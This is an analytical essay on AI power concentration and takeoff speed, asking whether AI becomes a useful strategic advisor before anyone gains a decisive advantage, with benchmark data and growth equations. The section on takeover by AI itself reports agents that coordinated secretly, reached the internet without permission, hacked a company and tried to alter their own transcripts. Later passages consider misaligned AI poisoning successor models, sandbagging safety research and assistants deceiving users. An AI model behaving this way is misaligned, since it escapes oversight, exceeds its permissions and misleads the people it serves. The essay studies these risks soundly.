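Whoever seizes a state controls only that state at first. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, another Forethought article, Torges (2026) accounts for the step from one country to the whole world by estimating a chance of about 70 percent that some country achieves a decisive strategic advantage. He estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.

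Heads of government are involved in more than half of that risk. The most dangerous routes, in Torges's view, are an autocracy overtaking the democracies (2 to 10 percent) and a democratic leader allying with a major AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points, mainly because their own governments could notice and stop them. Torges added up the midpoints of wide ranges based largely on gut estimates, so his ranking of the routes is more informative than the total.

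### Takeover by AI itself

An AI system could use any of these routes on its own behalf. Torges notes that the capabilities a misaligned AI would need to take over would also let a person with an obedient AI do so. The misaligned AI would also have to escape human control. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents work on cyber tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A takeover would also involve coordination, intrusion and concealment, though on a far larger scale.

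How long this route takes depends on how much control people have already handed to AI. Cotra considers a world where AI runs both the American and Chinese militaries. If the systems on both sides are badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differ. The takeover could then be very quick, and neither country's AI would need to be ahead of the other's. A balance of power between rivals protects against the other routes, but it wouldn't help in this case.

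### How far ahead the leaders are

The leading AI developers are only months apart. Cotra observed in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years. AI Futures Project found a gap of about seven months between the United States and China on an index that combines many benchmarks. Dan Wang puts that gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026.

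The gap in computing power is much larger. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much as China, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one and regards computing power as America's real edge. As AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and can put more AI workers into its economy and, if needed, its military. Spies can't steal data centres, so this lead is also more secure than a seven-month lead in software, which they could wipe out by stealing a model.

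Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States can't. If four American companies shared a ninefold advantage equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project. The size of the lead therefore depends on whether the competitors are countries or companies.

### Why a few months might be enough

Many people who worry about a fast takeoff think that leads of this size could become decisive. Their argument needs five premises:

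1. AI takes over AI research, and progress becomes much faster.
2. The leader stays about as many months ahead as before.
3. The same number of months then amounts to a much larger gap in capability.
4. A gap that large is enough to defeat or control everyone else.
5. The leader can use it before rivals catch up or intervene.

Estimates of takeoff length address how much AI research will speed up. If it does speed up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and progress becomes ten times faster for everyone. The six-month lead then contains five years of progress at the old pace. For comparison, Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best AI systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and that by September 2026, only about three years later, they could complete tasks that take hours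 to days.

The leader is less certain to stay the same number of months ahead. A rival with equal resources and equally good ideas would stay six months behind. One with far fewer chips would fall further behind, and one that stole the leader's latest model would catch up in software almost at once.

The weakest premise is that a large lead in AI capability is enough to dominate the world. Chan and colleagues argue that rival states, companies and branches of government can't keep one another in check once one of them is far better than the rest at planning and acting. Cotra thinks a company that pulled far enough ahead could leave law enforcement and the military wholly reliant on its AI, because no other system could defend against it. Both arguments are plausible for hacking and persuasion, where better thinking produces results quickly, but much less convincing for conquest, which needs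 machines and materials.

The leader also has limited time. If AI progress levels off at some ceiling, a rival six months behind will catch up six months after the leader reaches it, so the leader would have to act within those six months. That is plenty of time for a cyber attack and perhaps for winning over a government, but very little for building an arsenal that could defeat every other country.

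### Dominance after a slow takeoff

*Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) was an early attempt to separate decisive strategic advantage from the very fast takeoff people often link it with, in which one AI becomes uncontrollable before anyone can react. Kokotajlo made a more specific argument in 2019, assuming that AI would make the future resemble the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster.

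For much of human history, he reasoned, a thirty-year lead in technology wasn't enough to take over the world. During and after the Industrial Revolution it probably was, because weapons went out of date so quickly. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in the age of AI. Leads of that length are fairly common today. An AI company might also keep its lead by hoarding its discoveries, since it would have to keep them secret for only a few years, whereas an industrial country would have had to protect the secrets of its entire economy for decades.

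Kokotajlo later decided that this argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company is three years ahead of rivals that make 100 relevant discoveries a year, so they are 300 discoveries behind. If their pace rises tenfold, they can make 300 discoveries in less than four months. The lead time needed for dominance and the company's actual lead time both shrink to a tenth, so the company is no closer to dominance.

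Whether leads shrink like this depends on how much developers share. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's stock of ideas grows faster than its rivals' and its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart and are still three seconds apart at full speed, though the distance between them has grown. If instead 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, its rivals get most of the same acceleration, and the lead in time shrinks greatly. AI companies now keep their strongest models to themselves for a while, which brings the situation somewhat closer to complete secrecy.

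Under the revised view, one actor could still become dominant after a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo thinks a company that does 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano, whose forecast of a gradual takeoff Kokotajlo was responding to, agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company could dominate by first capturing a state. The chance of a decisive advantage in a slow takeoff is therefore lower than Kokotajlo first argued, and it depends more on countries than on companies.

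### How rivals could keep up or strike back

Rivals may get the technology too. The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff is more likely to leave several competing powers, because commercial developers will probably license their systems and competitors will have time to catch up with their own. A company that refuses to sell its best AI also gives up revenue that its competitors can spend on chips and staff. Chan and colleagues add that AI could make the balance of power more stable if it helps most in areas where defenders have the advantage. But the technology takes time to spread, and in a fast takeoff the systems rivals buy might already be badly out of date.

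Espionage can be quicker. Torges lists the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among the ways an autocracy could overtake the democracies. In its mid-2026 update, AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents, so a determined state can probably steal a great deal. Theft may become harder once AI systems do most of the research and few people know the important secrets. A thief would also need chips to run a stolen model. A country with a ninth of its rival's computing power could run about a ninth as many copies.

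Rivals could also sabotage data centres, power supplies or chip factories. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals to take or threaten preemptive action. Sabotage might prevent anyone from dominating, but it could also start a war over an advantage that nobody has yet. Rivals can use sabotage only if they realise in time how far ahead the leader is, which is difficult when the most advanced systems are secret.

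Nuclear weapons make conquest by force especially hard. If a country could launch 500 warheads and an attacker could destroy or intercept 98 percent of them, ten would still reach their targets. The attacker would have to find submarines, disable well-protected command systems and build missile defences that work the first time they are used in a real attack. Very advanced AI might be able to do all this, but it would take much longer than hacking a bank.

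Deterrence does much less against the other routes. A government can't credibly threaten nuclear war over a rival's rapid economic growth. Its missiles are useless against a coup in its own capital, and they would become a danger if a hostile AI controlled them.

### Why no single milestone closes the window

The same AI could be decisive in one setting but not another. One example is top-expert-dominating AI, which at least matches the best human experts. According to Chan and colleagues, once AI reaches expert level at research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company's present computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. If only one country had such a workforce, had already automated its army and much of its industry, and faced rivals whose computer defences depended on human programmers, it might dominate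 them without AI smarter than the best human experts.

Superintelligence might not be decisive if three countries reached it within a few weeks of one another. Each would have superintelligent defences, and each might still have nuclear weapons that the others couldn't disable. None could dominate the others until one pulled further ahead or found a way around their defences. Similarly, a firm that kept its superintelligence in a single data centre might remain vulnerable to its government for months.

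AI may also become decisive in one area while still ordinary in others. Another reader of Kokotajlo's review distinguishes a broad advantage, which spans many capabilities, from a tall one, which is overwhelming in a single important capability. AI that was vastly superhuman at hacking might give its holder a tall advantage while still too weak at other work to count as top-expert-dominating. Chan and colleagues suggest that such uneven progress could also help, by giving society more time to respond before AI becomes superhuman in general.

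A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive therefore isn't enough to predict when the window closes. The forecaster also has to say who will have the system, how far behind the others will be, what defences those others will have, and how much of the army and economy AI will already run.

### When the window closes early

People can lose the ability to change course before anyone is able to dominate. Kokotajlo wrote in his review that he had come to focus less on decisive strategic advantage and more on points of no return. Suppose AI becomes decisive in 2030, but an event in 2028 makes the outcome impossible to change. Advisors that became useful in 2026 would have two years to help instead of four.

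Some points of no return would be deliberate commitments. A government might hand so much of its military to AI that it could no longer defend itself if it changed its mind. Others could come from a race for resources. In October 2026, Forethought published an article on whether a first mover could lock everyone else out of outer space. If it could, rivals might permanently lose access to most of the resources humanity could ever use, even while they were still safe from conquest on Earth.

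People could also lose control of AI early. Chan and colleagues expect that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems in AI systems. A misaligned system might then "poison" the development of its successors. It wouldn't need to be able to defeat anyone, as long as its successors kept its goals and nobody noticed. Secret loyalties that a person builds into an AI could work the same way if later systems inherit them. In both cases, the decisive event might happen inside a company years before it had any visible effect.

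People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. As AI replaces people, that need disappears. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more workers. The paper argues that this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if AI improves only gradually and no system ever tries to take power.

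It's hard to say when such a process would become irreversible. Elected governments could undo much of it by law as long as they control their own police and armies, and good advisors might help them notice it sooner. But a slow takeoff gives the process more time to run, so people would not remain in charge for all of the extra years before anyone can dominate.

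## Whether useful advice comes before decisive capability

Useful advice has already come first by the lowest standard. AI was probably giving ordinary people useful advice by late 2025, and in December 2026 nobody could yet use AI to dominate everyone else, so that window has lasted about a year. The order is still uncertain for strategic advice, the kind the minister would need on her treaty, because AI has not clearly reached that threshold. If decisive capability arrives first, strategic advice will come too late to guide governments through takeoff.

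### Reasons to expect advice first

An AI advisor can leave most of the work to people. The minister's advisor has to read a draft, compare options and explain its reasoning. She and her staff do the negotiating, and they can reject a bad suggestion. An AI that seized power on its own would have to act for weeks or months against opponents, with nobody correcting it. Suppose its plan has 200 steps, it gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the plan. It would succeed about 13 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 200). An advisor with the same error rate would be extremely useful.

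This argument is weaker if a person is using the AI to gain power. A general or chief executive could correct the AI's mistakes, so an AI that was only an excellent planner might help him take over a state. If only one side has the best strategic advice, that advice could bring decisive capability closer. But the general or executive would also need soldiers, machines or hacking systems to carry out the plan, while a minister can benefit from good advice with the staff she already has.

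Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) points out that technological progress rarely has large discontinuities, so AI well short of human level across the board should be capable enough to change a great deal. Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff rests on a similar idea. This implies that mediocre strategic advisors will come before excellent ones, and mediocre hacking systems before overwhelming ones. But an overwhelming hacking system could still arrive before a good advisor, because each ability could improve smoothly at its own speed.

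Current systems provide more direct evidence. AI already matches strong human forecasters on many short-term questions, and Forethought thinks existing systems are close to ones that could transform how people make decisions. But this evidence concerns the ordinary-user and expert thresholds, where there is least doubt that useful advice comes before decisive capability.

### Reasons to expect the reverse

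AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits the method with gains in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

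Much of AI research is easy to check. Each time Anthropic releases a model, its staff give the model code that trains a small AI and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible. Timing the code shows whether each change worked. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. By contrast, a minister might wait years to find out whether a treaty had made the world safer.

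AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research while its political judgment is still ordinary. It would then help build more capable successors, which would improve soonest at other tasks whose results a computer can check, such as breaking into other computers. AI might develop good judgment on contested questions only after somebody had a decisive lead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about a similar problem in AI safety, which he calls "uneven capability arrival".

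Some judgment can be checked, though. Forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, and Carlsmith singles out forecasting because it gives clear numerical feedback for training and testing. Some of what the minister needs may therefore improve quickly. Automated researchers might also discover better ways to train judgment, so that it lags only a little behind checkable work.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

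Carlsmith raises this worry in an essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety", which means using AI labour to make AI development safer without waiting for people to make a breakthrough in alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the motives people intend. He wants AI to help people build more capable systems safely, judge how risky those systems are, and hold back development when necessary.

He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely improves safety research, forecasting and coordination, which lets people use the next generation safely too. He hopes the safety loop will keep ahead of the capabilities loop or restrain it.

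The sweet spot is the range of capability in which AI could radically improve safety but could not disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Stronger countermeasures, such as better computer security, could raise the upper limit of this range. The lower limit may differ by task. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help with coordination before it can help with alignment research, so it could help negotiate a treaty while still being a poor safety researcher.

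The sweet spot is similar to the window, but the window can open and close earlier. AI could give a minister useful advice long before it could radically improve the world's safety. The window can close earlier because Carlsmith's upper limit concerns AI systems disempowering humanity. If a president used obedient AI to dominate every other country, the window would have closed even though the AI couldn't have seized power for itself.

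### From a range of capability to a length of time

A range of capability becomes a length of time when divided by the speed of progress:

length of the window = range of capability ÷ speed of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In mid-2026 AI Futures Project estimated that the best models were gaining 15 points a year on it. Suppose, for example, that AI becomes decisive 30 points after it starts giving good strategic advice. The window would last two years at that rate and about ten weeks at ten times that rate. Nobody knows the real distance, and it could be zero.

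If progress accelerates, AI takes longest to cross the early part of the range. Suppose it gains the first 10 points at 15 points a year, the next 10 at 30 and the last 10 at 60. These take eight, four and two months, so the window lasts 14 months. If advisors become useful at a level 10 points lower, while progress is still at 15 points a year, the window grows by eight months, whereas defences that raise the decisive level by 10 points add only one month if the speed doubles again to 120.

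Capability is not really one scale. The researcher John Wentworth commented on Carlsmith's essay that treating it as one is "obviously an oversimplification", though acceptable in a toy model. Carlsmith agreed that he had left out complications for simplicity.

This simplification can hide cases where decisive capability arrives before useful advice. Suppose good strategic advice requires 20 more points of judgment and AI gains 10 a year, so it arrives in two years. Suppose decisive capability requires 60 more points of skill at hacking and weapons design and AI gains 40 a year, so it arrives in 18 months. The window is then minus six months, even though decisive capability started three times as many points away. Doubling both speeds would make the window minus three months. Faster progress can therefore shorten the gap without changing the order, as long as it speeds up both abilities by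 the same factor.

Wentworth also objected that different developers will reach dangerous capability, and the ability to handle it safely, at different times. A single line for "AI capability" also leaves out the possibility that one company's secret model is decisive while the models available to a ministry still give mediocre advice.

Carlsmith isn't confident that people will benefit from a sweet spot, and "especially not, for long". AI capable enough to radically improve safety might already be able to disempower humanity, and he adds in a footnote that the dangerous level of capability could even come first. Even if there is a sweet spot, AI may pass through it too quickly for it to matter.

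People might also spend a long time in the sweet spot and get little from it. They might be unable to tell good safety research from bad, or power-seeking AI systems might deliberately do safety research badly while doing other work well. The same could happen with advice. An AI that understands the treaty perfectly but misleads a minister about it would help her no more than an incompetent one.

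### Three paths

Forethought describes three ways the next stage of AI might unfold, and the window looks different on each of them.

On the silent intelligence explosion path, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough starts a rapid intelligence explosion. Extremely advanced AI then arrives in a world whose governments and other institutions are much as they are now. The strategic window would be very short or missing. People might have had useful everyday advice for years beforehand, but it would have done little to prepare them. Forethought thinks that preparing to automate safety research would be especially important on this path, and that preparing a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period would perhaps be worthwhile.

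On the turbocharged economy path, AI takes on increasingly ambitious work in many industries, and the intelligence explosion comes later. People learn by trial and error to handle AI agents of roughly human ability. Research speeds up in every field but still needs humans. The window could last for years, but different people might be in charge by the end, and a long window would be less valuable if the people who needed the advice could no longer act on it. Forethought warns that governments may struggle to keep up with industry, and that this path could lead to mass unemployment, secretive decisions by small elites, or war.

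The epistemics-first path has the earliest and most useful window. "Epistemics" here means how people find out what is true. On this path, AI becomes part of how people get information, make decisions and coordinate, working in the background much as search engines do now. By the time much more powerful systems arrive, people who use good AI understand their situation better than anyone can today, and very large groups may be able to deliberate together. But these systems could also mislead people on the same scale. If most people's assistants actively deceived them, the window wouldn't open, however widely AI was used.

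Many people who plan for advanced AI focus on something like the silent path. Forethought sees two possible justifications for this. AI might advance too quickly for other uses of it to spread first, or safety work might matter most on the silent path because few other people would be paying attention.

Forethought doubts both arguments. Against the first, it says that current systems are already close to transforming important activities, and that people can adopt a technology suddenly once it is good enough. Against the second, it thinks people often aren't well placed to help in a silent intelligence explosion, and that they can also have an unusually large influence on the other paths. Early changes are easier to predict, and only people alive before them can prepare for them. Forethought suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because a world that has barely changed is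 easier to picture, but it doesn't think working on that path is clearly a mistake. It is more confident that the order matters than it is about which order to expect.

Events in 2026 have made a fully silent path to an intelligence explosion less likely, because AI's effects are already more than modest. In one programme, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. But METR has found that AI research is accelerating inside Anthropic, which is a reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy or public debate before an intelligence explosion.

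### Research taste in 2026

Whether useful advice comes before decisive capability depends partly on whether AI gets good at research before it gets good at judgment in general. Research taste is a useful test because only part of it is easy to check. Experiments are fairly easy to judge once somebody has set the problem and how to score the results, but it is much harder to check whether the problem was worth choosing.

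AI has already reached expert level at running experiments on a problem that someone else has set. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. A separate AI wrote all the code, so the test measured how well each model chose experiments and learned from them. The baseline was the best attempt on each task by any of the recruited human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline with an experiment compute multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed about 43 percent as much computing power for its experiments to reach the same score.

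The speed of improvement is less clear. By one measure, the best models' taste doubled about every three months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by their final scores, it doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The choice of measure could greatly change a forecast of when the window will close.

AI does worse when it must invent a technique or carry out a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which recent models tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

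The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI system the research questions behind two conference papers, then asked the original researchers to grade its work. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports that the system ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck, but committed to hypotheses too early and reviewed its own work too leniently. It scored 2 out of 6 on one project and 1 out of 6 on the other. The system used Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than the one that did best on TasteVal, and some experts thought tighter controls would have fixed part of the problem.

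Anthropic's data show a similar weakness. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another AI, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But when the company chose moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The rise to 64 percent is real progress, but it doesn't mean AI has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff.

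### Judgment without an answer key

Tests that depend on human opinion show a larger gap. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for the researchers themselves and 50 percent for random guessing. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at long practical tasks, did no better than chance.

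Some of this gap might close quickly. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned more. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the human researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 points either way because the test had only 92 pairs.

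METR reported a similar weakness in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated its tests. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

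The test closest to the minister's work comes from political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar, without knowing which were which. GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. Almost all the leading models released in 2026 had better designs than his, but their questions were mostly worse.

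That conclusion is shaky because the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Baig and colleagues had the same problem. Before discussion, the researchers in their study agreed with each other's preferences only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. If experts can't agree on what good judgment is, it is hard for an AI company to train a model to have it or for a minister to tell whether a model has it.

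In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched human communities in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches, which is nearly the opposite of the political science result. Guessing where a field is heading may be easier than choosing one valuable question within it, but the difference between the results also shows that "taste" covers several abilities that may not improve together.

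### Does decisive capability need good judgment?

AI generally does best when someone else has decided what counts as success. This makes it more likely that AI research will speed up before AI can give reliable strategic advice. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so progress could keep accelerating even if AI never develops good research taste. A few people could choose the research directions while AI does the rest of the work.

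Poor judgment could also delay the date the window closes. Brendan Halstead of AI Futures Project thinks it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will hold back even the automated coder. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times what AI actually handled at OpenAI and 41 times what it handled at Google. If real work requires judgment that benchmarks don't measure, AI research may take longer to automate than the benchmarks suggest.

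Which comes first also depends on how somebody gains power. An AI that took over by itself would have to predict how governments, armies and other AI systems would respond, with no automatic check on whether it was right. An AI that could do this could probably also give a minister excellent strategic advice, though it might not do so honestly. A person who wants to dominate others needs much less from AI, because he can choose the aims himself and use AI for hacking, weapons design and surveillance. Decisive capability is therefore most likely to come before useful advice when people rely on their own judgment and use AI to carry out their plans.

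### How to recognise a missing window

The strategic window would be negative if AI became decisive before it crossed the strategic threshold. Proof of this would come too late to use, so people have to look for earlier signs.

If a company no longer needed people to choose its research directions, but its best model still scored about 60 percent on TASTE and trailed good human forecasters on conditional questions, that would show that AI can automate AI research without broader judgment. There would then be less reason to expect good advice to arrive in time, though the window might still be open because the company would still need to turn its lead into dominance.

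The length of checkable tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. If that continued through 2027 while AI-designed evaluations stayed borderline, the gap between the two abilities would widen over several generations of models, and useful advice would be less likely to come before decisive capability. If models instead caught up with researchers on TASTE and produced evaluations that METR wanted to use, advice would be more likely to come first. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so it may not be clear which is happening.

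People could also miss a window that does exist. Suppose AI becomes a good strategic advisor in early 2028 and decisive capability arrives at the end of that year, but convincing evidence that the advice is good appears only in 2029. Useful advice would have come almost a year before decisive capability, but a careful minister would have had no good reason to trust it until the window had closed.

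## How long the window lasts when software drives progress

The length of the window is the range of capability it covers divided by the speed of progress. In a software-driven takeoff, that speed keeps changing because every improvement to AI affects how quickly the next one comes. Most forecasts of such a takeoff start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Small changes to the equation's two exponents can lengthen the takeoff from under two years to more than a decade.

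### The growth equation

In the version for AI, A stands for software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company gets out of each unit of computing power. C is the computing power that runs its AI researchers, and it stays fixed because the aim is to see what software can do without more chips. Once AI does all the research, the company's research workforce is proportional to C × A. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Efficiency then grows like this:

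dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the gain in efficiency per year, and the constant δ reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress at λ = 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast at λ = 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A team of fixed size would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year at β = 0, while at β = 1 its percentage gain would halve each time efficiency doubled.

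Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. Each time efficiency doubles, the company has twice as many researchers, which doubles the growth rate, but the remaining ideas are harder, which cuts it by about 30 percent. The growth rate is then about 40 percent higher, so the next doubling takes less time. If β were larger than λ, the harder ideas would slow growth more than the extra researchers sped it up, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

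The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software would make AI about 2.3 times as efficient. The company could then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, but it needs only twice as many to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, so progress accelerates. At r = 1, efficiency grows by a steady percentage, and below 1 its growth slows.

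Published values of r are easy to misread because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for 1 + λ − β rather than for the returns to research effort. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, but when λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the returns to research effort are 2 while Ord's r is 1.5.

### How long a thousandfold gain takes

Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts recent growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year and attributes half of AI progress to software, which works out at slightly more than a tripling. Write p for λ − β and g for the growth rate at the start, which is ln 3, or about 1.1. Adding up the time that each small gain takes gives the number of years until efficiency has grown K-fold:

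years = (1 − K^(−p)) ÷ (p × g)

When p is exactly 0, growth is exponential and the formula becomes ln K ÷ g. For a thousandfold gain, K is 1,000:

| p | r, if λ = 1 | Years for first tenfold gain | Years for second | Years for third | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.24 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 6.3 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.66 | 4.22 | 6.69 | 13.6 |

Suppose a thousandfold gain is enough to make AI decisive. At p = 0.5, a minister whose AI advisor is already good when AI takes over the research has about 21 months to use it before that point. If the advisor becomes good only after the first tenfold gain, she has about six months. At p = −0.2, she would have nearly fourteen years in the first case and almost eleven in the second.

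At p = 0.5, the formula also implies that efficiency becomes infinite about three weeks after the thousandfold gain. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this. Before then, efficiency would approach some limit or another part of the process would hold it back, and the equation would stop describing AI. It could still be accurate throughout the window.

The initial pace of progress matters as much as the exponents. If progress starts faster, all the times in the table shrink in proportion. Full automation might speed up software research immediately, and Forethought's middle guess is that it would do so by a factor of eight. A thousandfold gain would then take under three months at p = 0.5, about nine months at p = 0 and about 20 months at p = −0.2. An r below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a long window, because progress that starts this fast could produce large gains even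 as it slows.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) does this using staff numbers at the leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for the same AI performance is falling, and finds that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of 2.5 by the logarithm of 2.4 gives roughly the paper's central estimate of r, 1.07.

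Other estimates come from narrower fields with longer records. Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024, and Ho and Whitfill studied several areas of AI research in 2025. Tadepalli collects their results. The last column of this table applies the formula for a thousandfold gain to each central estimate, again with λ = 1 and efficiency tripling yearly at the start:

| Basis of the estimate | Central r | Range | Years for a thousandfold gain |
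|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13.8 |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 5.1 |
| Forethought's median assumption | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3.7 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 3.4 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.9 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the language-model range lies entirely above it. The evidence therefore suggests acceleration but does not establish it. Raising the estimate from 1.07 to 1.89 shortens a five-year takeoff to less than two years.

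Tadepalli argues that a single r is inadequate because the standard equation lets enough mediocre researchers replace any brilliant one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much research AI can do on tasks it has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Progress can keep accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by the tasks that still need people, and if only capability improves, the company spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks.

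The capability condition looks easier to meet. Its central estimate is 3.45, well above the required 1, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, and slow efficiency growth was the only obstacle in another 37 percent.

This is not a 49 percent chance of an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli says the data are too noisy for a precise probability and come from past AI development, not current work. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest growth did. Better data on how quickly the leading models are becoming more efficient would reduce the uncertainty more than exact knowledge of all the other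 inputs combined.

### From today's pace to ten times as fast

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Across three areas of AI research, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise the growth rate by 31 percent, so each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. They started with a doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent progress in training efficiency.

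After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI software would be 512 times as efficient as at the start and improving more than ten times as fast. Without acceleration, the same gain would have taken more than 40 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would now take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out any immediate jump in speed from automation, so it is conservative in that respect.

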